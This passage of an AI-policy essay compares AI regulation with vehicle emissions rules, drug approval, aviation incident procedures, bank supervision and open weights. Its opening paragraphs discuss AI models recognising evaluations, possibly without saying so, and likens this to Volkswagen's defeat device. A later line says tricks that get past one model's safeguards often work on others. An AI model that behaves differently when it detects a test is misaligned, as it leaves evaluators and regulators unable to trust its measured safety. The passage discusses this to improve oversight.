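Carmakers must also describe every component that adjusts the emissions controls in response to conditions such as speed or temperature. AI developers cannot do the same, because nobody can list everything in a neural network that might respond to signs of a test. They also cannot simply delete a model's ability to recognise tests, as Volkswagen could delete the software that detected emissions tests. They might train a model to stop mentioning tests, but Mowshowitz notes that GPT-6 Astra could already recognise tests without mentioning them. OpenAI warned in that model's system card that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

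Re-approval triggers and pre-approved change plans both depend on test scores, so they are weaker when a model can recognise the tests. Developers should measure how often each new version recognises each important test, and publish the figure next to the score. A test that a model almost always recognises is poor evidence of how the model will behave in use, and the developer should replace it. The International Transport Forum similarly recommends that authorities keep updating and randomising the test scenarios for automated vehicles, because manufacturers could otherwise design vehicles to pass a known set.

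### Medicines, aviation and finance

Medicines regulators have more experience than vehicle regulators with harm that appears late and is hard to trace. Merck withdrew the painkiller Vioxx in September 2004, five years after its American approval, when a randomised trial found more heart attacks and strokes among patients taking it than among those on a placebo. Heart attacks are common, so a doctor whose patient had one would have had little reason to suspect the drug. Long randomised trials could reveal similarly hard-to-trace effects of chatbots, for example on users' mental health. But Vioxx stayed the same for five years, whereas the Astra model that OpenAI released in September 2026 had a successor after 75 days. For frequent updates, the FDA's change plans for medical devices are a better precedent than its rules for drugs.

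Medicines law also offers a useful way to regulate products with many uses. The FDA approves a drug for particular conditions. American doctors can prescribe it for others, but the manufacturer generally cannot promote those other uses. A regulator could similarly let people ask a chatbot anything, but allow the provider to advertise it for medical advice only after an assessment of that use. This would limit what the company promises without requiring limits on the model itself.

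The International Transport Forum wants formal procedures, modelled on aviation's, to ensure that all the companies involved learn from each safety incident. It also wants incident reports to include figures on how far and where the vehicles drove. Such procedures would suit AI well, because a trick that gets past one model's safeguards often works on others. But they would be harder to organise, because AI companies guard their methods closely. Anthropic, for example, redacted much of METR's evidence because the evidence might help competitors. Aviation's procedures also start with an event that somebody has noticed, so they would not help find diffuse harm.

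The best precedent for addressing risks before release is the supervision of banks and insurers, which Ball and Ramakrishnan cite in support of regulating AI companies as a whole. An AI supervisor with similar powers could examine a model during training or internal use, before a product regulator would have anything to approve. The other mechanisms would still be needed, for example so that a hospital knows which version of a model it is using.

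None of these industries offers a good precedent for governing open weights. A drug's formula may be public, but making the drug still takes ingredients, equipment and skill, which a government can try to control. Copying a model's weights takes almost nothing. Running the largest models does require a lot of expensive computing hardware, so once their weights are published, controlling that hardware may be the only practical way to limit who can use them.
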